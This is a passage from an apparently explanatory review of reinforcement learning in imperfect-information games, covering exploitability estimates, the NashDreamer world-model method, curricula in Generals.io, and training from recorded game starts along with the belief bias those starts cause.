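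When a game is too large to calculate NashConv exactly, researchers can train an opponent to beat a frozen policy. Holeček and Lisý did this with ten PPO runs for each side and kept the most successful. The result is only a lower bound on NashConv, because a longer search might find a better exploit. In 13-card Goofspiel, this bound differed between methods whose win rates against each other showed no difference.

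### Learning from fewer real games

Holeček and Lisý tested NashDreamer, a method for settings where each game is resource-intensive, such as a slow simulation of a cyberattack. It learns a model of the game from real play and then trains the policy mostly on games that the model generates. During training, the model receives both players' observations and actions, because one player's data alone would not be enough to distinguish the rules of the game from the opponent's behavior.

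In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, regularised Nash dynamics with NashDreamer needed only about a quarter as many real interactions to reach the final exploitability of the ordinary version. Results in two larger games depended on the update rule. The table gives the estimated NashConv after equal amounts of training:

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised Nash dynamics | 0.356 | 1.155 |
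| The same with NashDreamer | 0.168 | 1.169 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| The same with NashDreamer | 0.763 | 0.817 |

In each game, NashDreamer clearly helped one rule and made little difference to the other. With its standard settings, it made learning worse in Leduc poker because the model could not properly distinguish the cards dealt. Even a tuned version sometimes dealt both players the same card. A wrong card in poker changes the value of every action, whereas a small error in predicting an image may be harmless. There is also little reason to accept this risk when games take little compute to simulate, as in Stratego.

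### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

The policy gradient at each decision is weighted by the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching it, so self-play can stall when the important decisions come only after a long series of correct moves. Straka and colleagues ran into this problem in Generals.io, where a beginner policy almost never finds the enemy base. They first placed the bases two to six steps apart, then increased the distance in five stages to the full 17 to 28 steps.

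In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) started some training games from positions in recorded play. To test this, they replaced each decision in Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel with a walk across a grid. To take an action, a player must reach its square in the minimum number of steps or forfeit. The grid does not change the strategy of the underlying game, so exploitability remains easy to compute.

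With walks of 20 steps, ordinary self-play in Goofspiel learned nothing useful and its exploitability stayed near 6, while training that began from recorded positions kept improving. A script generated the records by choosing actions at random but always walking correctly, so they covered the options more evenly than human games might.

Starting training in the middle of a game can also teach the wrong beliefs. Suppose training on the bluffing game always began just after a bet, with High and Low equally likely. Calling would be worth 0 and folding −1 whatever player 1's policy was, so player 2 would learn to call every time. In the real game, player 1 could then stop bluffing and earn 1/2 instead of 1/3.

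Lanier and colleagues built a similar game to demonstrate the effect. When all training games started from recorded positions, exploitability stayed above 0.7, even without the walks. They greatly reduced the bias by starting half the games from the beginning and giving the network an input that shows which kind of start each game had. The network can then learn to walk from the recorded positions and learn correct beliefs from the complete games. In Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, there was little bias even without complete games.

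Kalogiannis and Farina's exploration scheme does not distort the exploring player's own beliefs, because the probability that the player's own moves lead to a position cancels out of the posterior. But the player has to make every move on the way to a rare position, whereas starting from a recorded position skips those moves.
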